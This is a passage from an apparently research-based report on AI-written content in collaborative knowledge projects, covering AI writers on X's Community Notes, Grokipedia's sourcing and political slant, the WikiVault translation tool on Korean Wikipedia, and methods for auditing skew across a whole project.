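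The algorithm receives no information about raters' politics. It finds the values that best reproduce all the ratings, so raters who keep agreeing with one another end up with similar viewpoint numbers. In practice these numbers follow politics closely, negative for raters on the left and positive for those on the right. The algorithm also pulls every note's score towards zero, so a note needs a good number of ratings to score highly.

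In an invented example, 80 left-leaning raters (*f*ᵤ = −1) and 20 right-leaning raters (*f*ᵤ = 1) rate two notes. A helpful rating counts as 1 and an unhelpful one as 0. μ is 0.2, all raters are equally generous (*i*ᵤ = 0), and a note needs a score of 0.4. All left-leaning raters find Note A helpful, and no right-leaning raters do. In each group, 70% find Note B helpful.

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
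| Left-leaning raters who find it helpful | 100% | 70% |
| Right-leaning raters who find it helpful | 0% | 70% |
| All raters who find it helpful | 80% | 70% |
| Note's viewpoint, *f*ₙ | −0.5 | 0 |
| Note's score, *i*ₙ | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Outcome | not shown | shown |

For Note A, the equation has to give 0.2 + *i*ₙ − *f*ₙ = 1 for the left and 0.2 + *i*ₙ + *f*ₙ = 0 for the right. Adding the two gives *i*ₙ = 0.3, and *f*ₙ is then −0.5. The algorithm attributes much of Note A's support to its viewpoint, so the note fails even though more people liked it. (The example leaves out the pull towards zero, which would lower both scores.)

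If a model kept writing notes like Note A, few of them would be shown. This makes bridging a much stronger check on political lean than a single editor's judgement. But the viewpoint term captures only disagreements that follow the divide between the raters. If a model's notes always cite the same news agency and neither side objects, *f*ₙ stays at zero and the lean doesn't lower the notes' scores. If both sides like the lean, it raises their scores.

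Li and colleagues foresaw a version of this problem. They warn that models might settle on one bland, "optimally inoffensive" style to pass review, and that notes could become persuasive enough to win approval without being accurate.

### What left, right and centre made of a model's notes

For *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026), Li and Bakker ran their own AI writer on X from November 2025 to January 2026. Grok searched for evidence, and GPT-5 mini decided whether a post needed a note and wrote it. The AI writer published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. Li and Bakker used 108,169 ratings from 42,521 raters to compare these notes with 1,332 that people wrote on the same posts.

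X showed 13.1% of the model's notes and 18.0% of the human notes. This comparison is unfair to the model because AI writers could see a post only after enough users had flagged it, and when a post had both kinds of note, the human note usually came first. The model's notes also received fewer ratings, with a median of 22 compared with 51 for the human notes, and having few ratings keeps a note's score down.

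Individual ratings avoid some of this problem. On a scale from 0 (not helpful) to 1 (helpful), centrist and left-leaning raters scored the model's notes about 0.10 higher than the human ones. Among right-leaning raters, the advantage was only about 0.01. Li and Bakker describe the model's notes as more popular across the political spectrum, which is correct on average, but their fitted curve shows raters well to the right preferring the human notes.

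When the researchers recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, the model's notes still scored slightly higher, at 0.21 against 0.18. A slightly larger share of the model's notes would also have been shown, but that difference could be due to chance.

Judging by the ratings, the model's notes therefore leaned mildly toward one viewpoint compared with the human notes. The bridging algorithm is designed to discount such one-sided support. We can't tell from the ratings whether right-leaning raters disliked the content, the sources or the label identifying the notes as AI-written.

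The choice of sources differed more clearly. The model cited Reuters in 7.7% of its notes, compared with 1.6% of the human notes, and it also cited the BBC, CNN and the fact-checking site Snopes more often. People linked more often to posts on X, in 18.7% of their notes compared with 4.2% of the model's. Raters who found a note at least somewhat helpful credited it with good sources 58% of the time when the model had written it and 51% of the time when a person had.

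Reviewers encouraged this source skew. It is easy to defend, because the outlets the model cited scored higher on independent ratings of reliability. It is also small. Reuters gained about six percentage points, whereas the three outlets in the thousand-citations example gained fifty. An AI writer that favoured a less reliable outlet might have met more resistance.

When raters criticized a note, they were more likely to say it wasn't needed if the model had written it. They gave this reason in 37% of their critical ratings of the model's notes and 26% of those of human notes. Often the model had corrected a joke as if it were a serious claim.

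### When reviewers can ask for changes

Raters can only approve or disapprove of ordinary notes. In February 2026 X added collaborative notes, which raters can also help rewrite. An experienced contributor flags a post, Grok drafts a note, and other contributors rate the draft and suggest changes, which the system may adopt.

De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026), in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, analysed all 19,146 versions of these notes up to 5 May and 211,850 ratings and suggestions. The notes became more helpful as people worked on them, especially when a suggestion challenged the draft's main claim. The researchers used language models to sort the suggestions, and by their count the system took up 38% of criticisms of sources and 31% of editorial corrections, but only 1% of value judgements. It also rarely acted on the fifth of suggestions that concerned Community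 Notes policy, such as whether the post needed a note.

So reviewers could change what a draft said more easily than whether it was written. The people who rated collaborative notes were also a narrow group. They were more politically polarised than other raters and had rated almost four times as many notes. Fewer than half of those who rated a first version returned to rate the second. A collaborative note typically had five raters, and only 1.8% of these notes were shown, compared with 14.1% of other AI notes and 9.0% of human ones. Closer review may produce a better note, but it needs more volunteers than X has found.

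### A few writers, half of the notes

All this would matter little if AI wrote only a few of the notes, as it did for a while. In *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a study for the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, Purnell (2026) counted 31,464 notes by 24 AI accounts between September 2025 and March 2026. They made up 7.4% of all notes and 13.9% of those that X showed.

X showed 18.0% of these AI notes and 8.9% of the human ones. The AI notes did better in every main subject area, including politics (15.8% against 5.7%) and celebrities and entertainment (22.2% against 11.2%). Purnell takes this as a sign of quality, and raters approved 89% of the AI notes that received a final verdict, compared with 69% of the human ones. But the two groups wrote about different posts. AI writers work from posts that users have questioned, while people can write about anything, including posts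 that hardly anyone sees or rates. When Li and Bakker compared notes on the same posts, X showed the human notes more often. Their model was at a disadvantage in timing, so neither comparison is enough to tell which notes are better.

Purnell's figures on sources are similar to Li and Bakker's. Every AI note cited at least one source, and Reuters, the BBC and Snopes were again among the most cited, although the top ten also included Al Jazeera, the New York Times and Fox News. Those ten sites received about 30% of all AI citations, while the top ten for human notes received about 4% of human citations. The size of that gap is doubtful because links to X make up only 2.3% of human citations in Purnell's count, which is hard to reconcile with the much higher rate Li and Bakker found.

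Purnell's main worry is that a small number of operators, whose identities and models are mostly unknown, could come to control much of what users see and "inject a consistent bias". In Purnell's view, the bridging requirement protects only partly against this. In the study, seven accounts had already written 74% of the AI notes. Each wrote more than two thousand notes in seven months, while only one human contributor wrote more than a thousand in the same period.

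Purnell expected AI to write 10–20% of all notes by mid-2026, but its share grew much faster. In the first three weeks of May, eight AI accounts wrote 50.3% of the notes that X showed, according to the news site Indicator. It also reported that the accounts' languages and topics reflected how their operators had set them up. Keith Coleman, who runs the product at X, replied that the growing number of AI notes shows that people clearly value them. *Helpful Community Notes on X, by type of author*, an online tracker, put the AI share at 53.6% in mid-May, after a peak of almost 59% on 5 May.

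Eight accounts may use fewer than eight models and have fewer than eight operators. X's own AI writer, the Community Writer, uses several accounts and two versions of Grok. Its builders, Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* that in June it wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that X showed.

| Period | Writers counted | Share of notes shown | Source |
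|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 to March 2026 | 24 AI accounts | 13.9% | Purnell |
| First three weeks of May 2026 | Eight AI accounts | 50.3% | Indicator |
| Mid-May 2026, seven-day average | All AI accounts, plus collaborative notes | 53.6% | *Helpful Community Notes on X, by type of author* |
| 2–29 June 2026 | X's Community Writer alone | 52% | Miller and colleagues |

By June, one system was writing more than half of the notes readers saw, so Community Notes is the clearest large example of a project that depends on something close to a single model. X was also showing 86% more notes a day in September 2026 than a year earlier.

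### Nobody rates the notes that no one wrote

Miller and colleagues stress that people still control which notes appear. This is true of any given note, and the bridging algorithm gives real weight to their disagreements. But the algorithm can only act on notes that someone has proposed, and a skew can arise before then.

Suppose that supporters of two parties each publish 100 misleading posts. An AI writer produces accurate notes on 60 posts from one side and 30 from the other, and raters of every viewpoint approve all 90. No note is slanted, so there is no reason for the algorithm to block any of them. But readers see twice as many corrections of the first party as of the second, and may conclude that the first party misleads people twice as often.

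Neither Purnell nor Miller and colleagues report whether AI writers favour a party in this way. The builders do explain how X's writer picks its posts. Users make the first selection. A post becomes available to AI writers when someone questions it, for instance by asking Grok whether it is true. As more people request a note, the post moves into smaller, higher-priority lists. The largest list took in about 24,000 posts a day in June.

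The Community Writer then narrows this down with a program that predicts which posts will end up with an approved note. In June the program let through 17% of the posts on the largest list. Before filtering, that list included 73% of the posts on which people got a note of their own approved. After filtering, it included 56%. A dropped post can come back if more users ask about it.

After this, Grok may classify a post as needing no note, and other programs reject drafts that seem unlikely to succeed. One compares each draft with the writer's recent successes and failures. Another tracks incoming ratings and can delete a note after as few as three.

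Each step spares volunteers from rating notes with little chance of being shown, and the Community Writer used only 22% of all ratings to produce its 52% of the notes shown. But each step also favours posts on which raters of different views have tended to agree. X's limits on AI writers favour these posts too. A writer's daily allowance depends on its approvals minus its rejections, as a share of its notes. At 10% it may publish 50 notes a day, and at 20%, 500. In Purnell's data, AI notes about celebrities were shown more often than AI notes about politics, so a writer that chose posts about celebrities could expect a larger allowance. The limits therefore give every AI writer the same incentive to avoid the most divisive posts, though whether they have changed the mix of topics is an open question.

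Raters have some say over which posts get notes, because they can object that a note isn't needed. In Purnell's study, this was the most common reason for marking an AI note unhelpful, given in 51% of such ratings, compared with 42% for human notes. But raters have no way to object that a note is missing.

### Human writers also choose unevenly

People never covered X evenly either. Many human notes warn about cryptocurrency scams, a subject that AI writers mostly ignore. De and colleagues cite 2026 research showing that notes tend to appear on topics that are easier to check. AI writers may make the coverage more even if they reach posts that volunteers neglected.

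Among posts with an approved note in June, 42% had no human proposal, and three-quarters of the posts with collaborative notes had no other kind of note. Miller and colleagues conclude that AI adds to human work, since people who saw an AI note were free to write a better one. Another explanation is that the AI often proposed a note first. The Community Writer's note was the earliest on 60% of the posts where it and somebody else both proposed notes, and a volunteer who finds a decent note already there has less reason to write another.

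People can also write about what the models overlook, which Li, De and colleagues hoped would reveal the models' blind spots. In June, 30% of the posts with an approved note had only human proposals. This safeguard depends on volunteers staying. Purnell found no sign that they were leaving, as people wrote between 54,000 and 70,000 notes a month up to March 2026. But that was before AI accounts began to write half of the notes shown.

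The reply is right that uneven coverage does not prove that AI has done harm. But thousands of volunteers used to choose the topics, each for their own reasons, so one person's change of interests hardly affected the mix. X can now change the mix by adjusting a single filter. Outsiders can at least look for such a change, because X has published the Community Writer's code, including the filter, and releases the notes and ratings as public data.

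## Two encyclopedias written with a model: Grokipedia and Korean Wikipedia

People still approve every Community Note, even when a model has written it. On Grokipedia, xAI's encyclopedia, Grok writes the articles and decides which corrections to accept. On Korean Wikipedia, by contrast, a few dozen volunteers have used a model to translate articles, and an ordinary community of editors has had to deal with the results.

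### How Grokipedia handles articles and corrections

xAI launched Grokipedia on 27 October 2025 with about 885,000 articles, and by August 2026 the site listed more than six million. Many of the first articles were hardly new. Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025), in *What did Elon change?*, copied almost the entire site in its first days and compared the articles with Wikipedia's articles of the same titles. On 56% of them, a notice stated that the content came from Wikipedia. On an embedding-based measure that gives identical texts a score of 1, these articles had an average similarity to Wikipedia's versions of 0.90, and the rest had 0.77. Some articles without the notice also copied Wikipedia word for word, including a grammatical slip in the one on an Indian power station.

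Readers can't edit the text, but they can suggest changes, which Grok is supposed to review. Each article has a public log of suggestions and decisions. According to the Tow Center for Digital Journalism, which studied the first few months, the median suggestion got a decision in about three minutes. Grok also proposed changes to its own articles, and from around January 2026 these outnumbered people's suggestions.

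Grok stopped reviewing suggested edits around 24 April 2026, according to *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone* (DiResta and Robertson, 2026), published on the website Lawfare that August. On the ChatGPT article, Grok approved 12 suggestions submitted on 24 April but had decided none of the later ones. The researchers then collected 34,519 articles with 225,496 suggested edits and found no decision from the previous three months. About 13,000 suggestions were waiting. To find out whether Grok was still revising articles without showing it, they compared archived copies of about 480 articles from before and after 24 April and found no changes to the text.

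Spam doesn't explain the halt, because the site had labelled 97% of the suggestions as factual updates, and before April it had accepted about three-quarters of those. The log has been unreliable since an apparent mass rewrite on 14 March. It now shows many accepted suggestions as rejected, because the software can no longer find the passages they referred to. For example, Grok approved ten changes to the article on the actress Prunella Scales, and nine of them now appear as rejected, although the article seems to contain them.

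A skew can persist on Wikipedia because nobody notices it, but since April, Grokipedia readers who notice one have had no way to correct it. DiResta, who has a personal stake in the matter, writes in *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities* that Grokipedia's original entry on her falsely accused a Stanford research team of censoring 22 million tweets during the 2020 election.

Even while the reviews worked, they offered little protection against a lean, because Grok was judging suggestions for articles it had written. A reviewer with the same lean as the author is unlikely to object to it. In the earlier formula, the model's share of contributions was close to one, apart from the text it had copied, and most of its lean could survive review. Grokipedia is therefore a good case for studying what an AI author does when people contribute little.

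### Grokipedia's sources

Triedman and Mantzarlis checked the citations in Grokipedia's launch version against Wikipedia's list of disputed sources. A smaller share of Grokipedia's citations than of Wikipedia's went to sources that Wikipedia's editors consider reliable, and a larger share went to sources they consider unreliable.

| | Wikipedia | Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Citations to "generally reliable" sources | 12.7% | 7.7% |
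| Citations to "generally unreliable" sources | 2.9% | 5.4% |
| Citations to blacklisted sources | 0.04% | 0.1% |
| Articles citing a blacklisted source | 0.6% | 5.5% |
| The same, for articles without the Wikipedia notice | 0.9% | 11.7% |

The figures for whole articles exaggerate the difference. At launch, Grokipedia cited about twice as many sources as Wikipedia, so each article had more chances to include a bad one. Shares of citations are a fairer comparison. Blacklisted sources made up nearly four times as large a share on Grokipedia, but that was still only about one citation in a thousand.

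The list also favours Wikipedia, whose editors wrote it and try to follow it, so the researchers repeated the test with outside ratings of news sites. Sites with fairly high ratings received 27.4% of Wikipedia's citations and 21.3% of Grokipedia's, while sites with very low ratings had three times as large a share on Grokipedia as on Wikipedia. Grokipedia cited the neo-Nazi forum Stormfront 42 times and the conspiracy site InfoWars 34 times, while Wikipedia cited neither. Most citations on both sites have no rating, so these tests cover only part of each encyclopedia. Triedman is a part-time contractor for Wikimedia Enterprise, a business arm of the Wikimedia Foundation, and did this work independently of it.

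Poor sources were most common on contested subjects. DiResta quotes a comparison of 2,056 articles on topics that Wikipedia's editors had marked as controversial, in which 21.7% cited a blacklisted source on Grokipedia, compared with 2.0% on Wikipedia.

Triedman and Mantzarlis found that Grokipedia also cited Grok, through 1,050 links to conversations that X users had with the chatbot and then shared. One is the source for a claim near the start of the article on the Belgian politician Guy Verhofstadt. In that conversation, a user had asked Grok to "dig up some dirt" on Verhofstadt, and Grok had described part of its answer as speculative. The feedback loop described earlier takes months because it depends on retraining. With shared conversations, a model's output can return to the encyclopedia as soon as the model retrieves the conversation, along with any slant from the user's question.

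*Epistemic Substitution* (Mehdizadeh, Khazaee and Hilbert, 2026) compares the kinds of sources that Wikipedia and Grokipedia cite. The paper first appeared in December 2025, and an October 2026 revision with new data covers 1,000 subjects from among Wikipedia's most heavily revised articles, with nearly 600,000 citations in the two encyclopedias together. News reports made up 43.5% of Wikipedia's citations and 30.9% of Grokipedia's. The share of academic sources was 2.7 times as high on Wikipedia. Grokipedia relied 2.7 times as much as Wikipedia on think tanks and campaigning organisations, and 4.9 times as much on posts by private individuals.

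This seems to contradict Triedman and Mantzarlis, who counted 19 academic websites among Grokipedia's 100 most-cited sites and only two among Wikipedia's. Much of the difference probably comes from different counting methods. Mehdizadeh and colleagues classified the cited work, so they counted a scholarly book as academic even if the link went to Google Books. About a tenth of Wikipedia's citations link to books on Google Books or the Internet Archive. The samples and the versions of Grokipedia also differed.

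Mehdizadeh and colleagues used a language model to classify citations, and a second model agreed with it on 82% of a sample of 400. When the models agreed, two human coders usually agreed as well, but when the models disagreed, the humans agreed with each other only 30% of the time. Errors of this size should not account for the large gaps between the encyclopedias, but distinctions such as news versus opinion are less certain.

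Grokipedia's citation rate varied little between articles, which looks like the mark of a single author. It averaged about 22 citations per thousand words, with a standard deviation of 5.5, while Wikipedia averaged 34, with a standard deviation of 16. Grok appears to cite at much the same rate whatever the subject, whereas Wikipedia's practice depends on who worked on the article. Yet Grokipedia's citations were spread more evenly than Wikipedia's across the eight kinds of source, so a single author can have very regular habits and still use a wide mix of sources.

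### Political framing

Early comparisons of political framing were small or covered only part of each article. A January 2026 study by Eibl and colleagues scored six pairs of articles and found that both encyclopedias mostly leaned left, but Grokipedia less so. In February, *Wikipedia and Grokipedia* (2026) compared the amount of praise and controversy in the opening sections of articles on US politics, geopolitics and conspiracy theories. Grokipedia mostly kept Wikipedia's narrative but presented particular people and organisations differently. Its openings on US politics were more flattering and focused less on conflict.

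In July, Vlahos, Bied and De Bie (2026) ran a much larger test in *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, comparing articles on 1,394 people from around the world who had served in government between 2016 and 2023. They took each politician's views from expert ratings of his or her party. They had Claude, Grok, Mistral and DeepSeek rate every article from −2 (strongly biased against the subject) to 2 (strongly biased in favour).

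The judges found bias in 39% of Grokipedia's articles and 30% of Wikipedia's, more often in the politician's favour than against. On Grokipedia, politicians' ratings were 0.22 points higher if their party was one standard deviation further to the right on economics, with the party's other positions held constant. Wikipedia had no clear pattern of this kind. Support for LGBT equality raised a politician's rating by 0.08 on Wikipedia and lowered it by 0.10 on Grokipedia. The two encyclopedias therefore leaned in different directions, Grokipedia more strongly.

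DeepSeek rated 87% of the articles neutral and Claude only 25%, but all four judges, including Grok, rated Grokipedia as the less neutral encyclopedia. The judges may share a bias, and the researchers didn't compare their ratings with those of people. The researchers also based their definition of neutrality on Wikipedia's rule. When they removed the definition and repeated the test on 100 pairs, 86% of the ratings stayed the same, so the definition probably didn't determine the result.

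An encyclopedia can lean in different directions for different people. *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (Koch and Posztos, 2026) compared the biographies of 1,162 American politicians in February and 1,614 in November. A classifier estimated how likely each sentence's author was to support conservatives and how likely to support liberals. The researchers subtracted the liberal probability from the conservative one and averaged the results over each biography.

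In February, 89% of Republicans' biographies read as more conservative on Grokipedia than on Wikipedia, by an average of 0.126. The average difference for Democrats' biographies was only 0.001. In November, after the apparent rewrite, the figures for the same people were almost identical, at 0.125 and 0.000, so the pattern wasn't specific to one version.

The Democrats' average conceals movement in both directions. For the 1,022 politicians who had voted in Congress, Koch and Posztos used a standard left–right score based on those votes, on which negative numbers are liberal. The difference between Grokipedia and Wikipedia fitted this line:

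shift to the right = 0.067 + 0.227 × score

The shift is 0.20 to the right for a strongly conservative politician (a score of 0.6) and 0.07 to the left for an equally strong liberal (−0.6). It is zero at a score of about −0.3, and the shifts for Democrats on either side of that point offset one another. Grokipedia's biographies therefore differ more by ideology than Wikipedia's do, which is why the researchers describe the spectrum as stretched.

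They conclude that Grokipedia does this instead of favouring a party. But their equation suggests that it does some of both, because a politician exactly in the middle, with a score of zero, still gets a biography that reads 0.067 further to the right. The average shift across all 98,013 biographies that the researchers could match, most of them not of American politicians, was only 0.002, so the pattern isn't visible in that average alone.

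The classifier also can't distinguish taking a side from describing one. Wikipedia reports that Ohio's governor, Mike DeWine, signed an abortion ban in 2019. Grokipedia's sentence begins "A longstanding pro-life advocate", which raises the estimated chance of a conservative author from almost zero to almost one, but the description may just be true. If Grokipedia mentions politicians' positions more often, its biographies will seem more partisan even if they endorse nothing. This also helps reconcile the study with the one by Vlahos and colleagues, in which socially liberal politicians got less favourable articles on Grokipedia, because an article can dwell on someone's liberal positions and still be unflattering.

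### Grok or xAI

These studies show that Grokipedia has a slant, but not whether the slant comes from the model or from the people who set up the encyclopedia. It could come from Grok's training, xAI's instructions for writing articles, or how sources are selected. Elon Musk presented Grokipedia as a correction to Wikipedia's alleged left-wing bias, so its designers may have wanted a shift to the right.

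Some of the evidence suggests that the bias was deliberate. At launch, 93% of the controversial articles lacked the notice about adapting Wikipedia, compared with 44% of all articles. Triedman and Mantzarlis suspect that Grok had different instructions for the two groups, and see hints of ideology in the rewritten articles. Tsirtsis and colleagues also found that a single guideline from X accounted for most of the political gap in Grok's comments on abortion posts. Grok's rating of its own encyclopedia fits this explanation too, because a model that can detect a departure from neutrality may have been following instructions when it wrote one. But the difference in Grok's ratings was tiny, 0.42 against 0.38 points of bias, and people often notice faults in their own writing only when they reread it.

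Other evidence points to the model. Koch and Posztos tested whether Grokipedia favoured Musk's political allies. The biographies of 27 Republicans in races where Musk's political action committee had spent at least $100,000 shifted right by 0.172, compared with 0.156 for 31 Republicans in similarly contested races. The difference could easily be due to chance, and the sample is too small to rule out modest favouritism. They suggest that a model may write about each politician in the voice of that politician's supporters. If so, another company's model might also move the biographies of left-wing and right-wing politicians further apart.

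Researchers could separate the explanations by having Grok and another model each write the same biographies twice, once with xAI's instructions and sources and once with Wikipedia's rules and sources. If both models produced the slant only with xAI's instructions and sources, xAI's design would be responsible. If only Grok produced it, and did so in both versions, the cause would be the model. To do this properly, researchers would need xAI's actual methods.

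Until then, Grokipedia is weak evidence about what would happen if Wikipedia's volunteers all used one chatbot, because the volunteers would write their own prompts and choose their own sources, and other people could revert their edits. It is better evidence about concentrated control. When one company chooses the author, the instructions and the reviewer, the slant can be systematic and can remain after the text is rewritten.

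Grokipedia may also have led people to edit Wikipedia more. Mehdizadeh and colleagues cite Leung and Strumpf's study of 1.4 million Wikipedia biographies, which found that those with a Grokipedia counterpart received more human editing after Grokipedia's launch. The increase was larger where the two versions differed more.

### A translation tool on Korean Wikipedia

Korean Wikipedia has long had too few editors. One editor estimated that it had about a tenth as many articles as English Wikipedia but only 2.5% as many active contributors. Translating English articles was an obvious way to grow, but ordinary translation tools broke the links, citations and templates in Wikipedia pages.

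In spring 2025, a Korean editor released WikiVault, a tool built with funding and advice from the association Wikimedia Korea. It shows an English article beside a language model's Korean translation, keeps the formatting, and lets editors revise the translation before publishing. It can also draft new articles from web searches, but almost everyone used it to translate.

Song, Yoo and colleagues (2026) studied the tool's first ten months or so, up to 23 February 2026, in *When the Commons Appropriates a Large Language Model*. They analysed the edition's public records and interviewed ten of the tool's 55 users. Yoo belongs to Wikimedia Korea and one interviewee later became a co-author, so the researchers weren't all outsiders.

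| | Number | Share of Korean Wikipedia's total |
|---|---|---|
| Editors using WikiVault | 55 | 0.11% |
| Edits | 9,566 | 0.63% |
| New articles | 7,607 | 11.1% |
| Added text | 220 million bytes | 27.0% |

The average WikiVault edit added nearly sixty times as much text as the average edit without it. The "model's share of contributions" in the earlier formula therefore depends on what is counted. It is 0.6% when counted by edits, which would seem no cause for concern, but more than a quarter when counted by text. Text is the better measure for most kinds of skew because readers see words and citations, not edits.

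Nearly 80% of the tool's users had made more than 1,000 edits before they first tried it, so newcomers didn't produce this flood. In the interviews by Zhou and colleagues, experienced editors checked a model's text most carefully, so Korean Wikipedia should be a favourable case for the idea that editors filter a model's output.

### What later editors changed

Song and colleagues tested whether WikiVault's text attracted more editing. They paired each of 1,767 existing articles that had received a WikiVault edit with one that never had, matching them on age, length, readership, recent editing and topic. They then compared how the two groups changed over the following weeks.

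One week after the WikiVault edit, the chance that a person edited the article was 8.2 percentage points higher than in the comparison group. The difference fell to 3.1 points in the second week and 1.9 in the third, and by the fourth it could have been due to chance. The chance that somebody removed text was initially 5.4 points higher than in the comparison group, and that difference followed a similar course.

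This is a sharp rise from before the tool arrived, when only about 1–3% of these articles were edited in a given week. It still implies that roughly nine in ten received no edit from a person in the week after a large block of translated text appeared. The figures include edits by the person who had used WikiVault, so some of the rise may be translators tidying up their own work. But they don't count reviewers who read an article and found nothing to fix.

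New articles received even less follow-up. The researchers paired 4,360 articles that editors had created with WikiVault with other new articles from the same week and broad subject area, all with an English counterpart. In the week they were created, the WikiVault articles were 14 percentage points more likely to have text removed. A week later, they were about two percentage points less likely to be edited at all, and after that the differences were small.

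Editors kept most of the text. The new articles were 68% longer than their counterparts at creation and still 65% longer twelve weeks later. We can't tell from length whether editors removed the sentences that gave an article its lean. But if the lean comes from which facts and sources an article includes, an article that keeps nearly all its text will keep most of its lean.

### English Wikipedia's choices in Korean

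The bias that worried Korean editors came mainly from English Wikipedia. An article reflects many decisions about what matters, whose view to present and how much the reader already knows, and a faithful translation keeps them all.

English articles may call an athlete one of the world's best if a source supports it, but one administrator interviewed thought this broke the neutrality rule as Korean editors understand it. The same administrator had to correct Central Asian names that English Wikipedia spells in a form derived from Russian. Another editor thought the English article on Malaysia was well written, but doubted that it reflected how Malaysians see their country or what Korean readers need to know. Other interviewees added background that English articles tend to assume readers already have.

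Editors also reused English Wikipedia's sources, largely on trust. One thought English Wikipedia's editors were well trained in judging sources, so generally didn't question their references. Another checked what was free online but couldn't easily get books held in foreign libraries, and concluded, "Ultimately, you have to trust it." Trusting the references is a reasonable way to save time when an article has a hundred of them, but it means that a bias in English Wikipedia's choice of sources passes into Korean Wikipedia without a second group of editors examining it.

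One interviewee had begun to notice more editors treating English Wikipedia's layout and style as simply correct. If that is common, the influence extends beyond translated articles to what Koreans write themselves. But the evidence is thin, because it comes from ten interviews, all with people who used the tool, and Song and colleagues didn't compare the sources or viewpoints of translated and locally written articles.

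This differs from the thousand citations, where the model itself favoured three news outlets. If the Korean editors had switched to another company's model, most of the imported lean would have remained, because it was already in the English text. Translating from several language editions would do more to reduce it, but WikiVault made that relatively less attractive. An editor who regularly translated from both English and Japanese said that translating from English had become much easier, while translating from Japanese still often had to be done line by line.

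The model could add its own bias through its word choice, as the editing experiments in an earlier section suggest. Nobody has measured this for WikiVault. Chatbot translations can also introduce errors. The Open Knowledge Association, a nonprofit, pays people to translate Wikipedia articles using chatbots. In 2026, 404 Media reported that Wikipedia editors had restricted some of the association's translators after finding false material in their articles, including citations that didn't support the text. An editor can catch such errors by checking a single article against its sources, but can't catch an imported preference for certain topics or outlets that way.

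### How the Korean community responded

WikiVault's builders expected problems and took precautions. Users had to turn the tool on in their settings, they saw a notice that they were responsible for reviewing the result, and the software added a provenance tag to each edit. Editors and researchers could later use these tags to trace the tool's effects.

The volume still overwhelmed the reviewers. Some users checked each translation against the original before publishing, but another usually published immediately and planned to review later. An interviewee put the backlog at 3,366 articles, though this number may include Korean Wikipedia's unreviewed translations from other tools. Editors set up a separate list for WikiVault's articles and formed a team to review them.

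When the backlog persisted, they tried to slow production. One interviewee, who valued the tool and feared that someone would propose banning AI altogether, suggested a limit. After a public discussion, the community introduced a daily cap per user on 23 February 2026. The study's data end that day, so they don't show whether the cap reduced the backlog.

Other editors warned on the edition's discussion board that Korean Wikipedia could become "a mirror of English Wikipedia", and the community organised an event for writing about local subjects. One volunteer travelled to the historic towns of Gongju and Buyeo to collect photographs and material that translation could not supply. Another noticed that reviewers had come to expect articles with the highest quality grade to include something found only in the Korean edition, such as material from Korean sources.

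This is the best real-world support so far for the claim that a community can correct a skew at the level of the whole project. Editors could see that too much text was coming from one place without finding fault with any particular translation. But this skew was unusually easy to recognise, because editors knew which encyclopedia the text came from, many of them read both languages, and the tag showed them how much of it there was. They would have none of these advantages in detecting a slight preference for one news agency over another. The cap was also mainly a response to the amount of unreviewed text, so editors might not have resisted a tool that produced less of it, or text that looked better.

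Translation doesn't seem to have displaced local writing. The amount of text added each week to articles with no English counterpart stayed roughly the same after WikiVault arrived. But if that rate holds while translations keep growing, local subjects' share of the encyclopedia will shrink.

### Machine translation in other editions

An older and larger experiment shows that a shared tool can also reduce a skew. In January 2019, the Wikimedia Foundation added Google Translate to the tool that volunteers use to translate articles between language editions. *The AI Democratization Paradox* (Zhu and Walker 2026, in *Management Science*) followed 132 editions from 2017 to 2020, comparing the 90 that gained access to Google Translate during that time with the 42 that did not. Google Translate was a neural translation system, not a chatbot, and editors chose which articles to translate and revised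 the drafts.

The new tool led to an average of about 71 extra translated articles per edition each month. By the last six months the gain was 119 a month, or 139% of the earlier average. Editors later deleted a smaller share of translations, and readers visited the new articles about as often as older translations, so the growth wasn't mainly filler.

Women were the subjects of 37.2% of the biographies translated after the change, compared with 17.7% of the biographies on English Wikipedia, the main source. Editors therefore translated women's biographies at about twice the rate that random selection would have produced. If an edition had 10,000 biographies, 17.7% of them about women, and its editors added 1,000 translations, 37.2% of them about women, the overall share would rise to 19.5%. This progress is slow, but editors could not have made it by arguing over existing articles.

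The editors deserve most of the credit. Google Translate didn't steer them toward women's biographies. It made translation faster, and they used the time they saved on a gap they cared about. Zhu and Walker compared the editors' choices with random selection, not with what editors had translated before 2019, so editors may have had this preference all along and only acted on it more often once they had the tool. A tool that recommended articles by popularity might have had the opposite effect.

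The gains were also uneven. Editions with the most active editors gained three to four times as many articles as middling ones, and more than ten times as many as the smallest. Differences in the quality of Google's translations didn't explain this, and the pattern remained when the researchers controlled for edition size. Small communities had too few people to use the tool and check its output. Coverage of sub-Saharan Africa, the Middle East and North Africa hardly grew, partly because there was little to translate.

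Meanwhile, the share of translations made from English Wikipedia rose from 68% to 81%. The tool therefore reduced the skew in who gets a biography but increased the skew toward English Wikipedia's version of a subject in translations.

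## Auditing the whole: how to find a skew that no single edit shows

Korean Wikipedia's editors knew how much text WikiVault had added because the software tagged every edit. In most projects, an auditor first has to find the model's text. The auditor then builds a comparison group of human text, chooses a measure for the suspected kind of skew, and works out how many edits are needed to distinguish a skew from chance.

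### Finding the model's text

Tags that show which tool created an article are the best evidence where they exist. Wikipedia's translation tool adds one to each article it creates. *Convergence in Science, Divergence in Religion* (2026), which compares how language editions frame the same subjects, checked 889 articles for this tag and for bot-like usernames. It flagged 13.3% of them, including 41.5% of those in Swahili. Without the flagged articles, its measure of how differently the editions treat religion fell only from 0.034 to 0.032. Any audit can repeat this test by leaving out the tool's articles. If the skew stays the same, those articles can't be its main cause.

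A tag shows which tool an editor used but not how much of the output the editor rewrote. Text pasted from an ordinary chatbot has no tag, so an auditor needs detectors to find it, which are programs that estimate whether a model wrote a passage.

Detectors of AI-written text do well on whole articles that a model wrote from a one-line request, but editors usually ask a model for something narrower. In *TSM-BENCH*, Quaremba, Black and colleagues (2026) had six models carry out common Wikipedia tasks. Four ready-made detectors were each more than 93% accurate on articles that GPT-4o had written from a one-line prompt. On the text GPT-4o wrote for those tasks, their accuracy fell to between 47% and 73%. Humans had written half of the texts, so guessing would score 50%.

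Training a detector on the task helps a good deal, as the English results show:

| What the model did | Detectors trained on the task | Detectors without such training |
|---|---|---|
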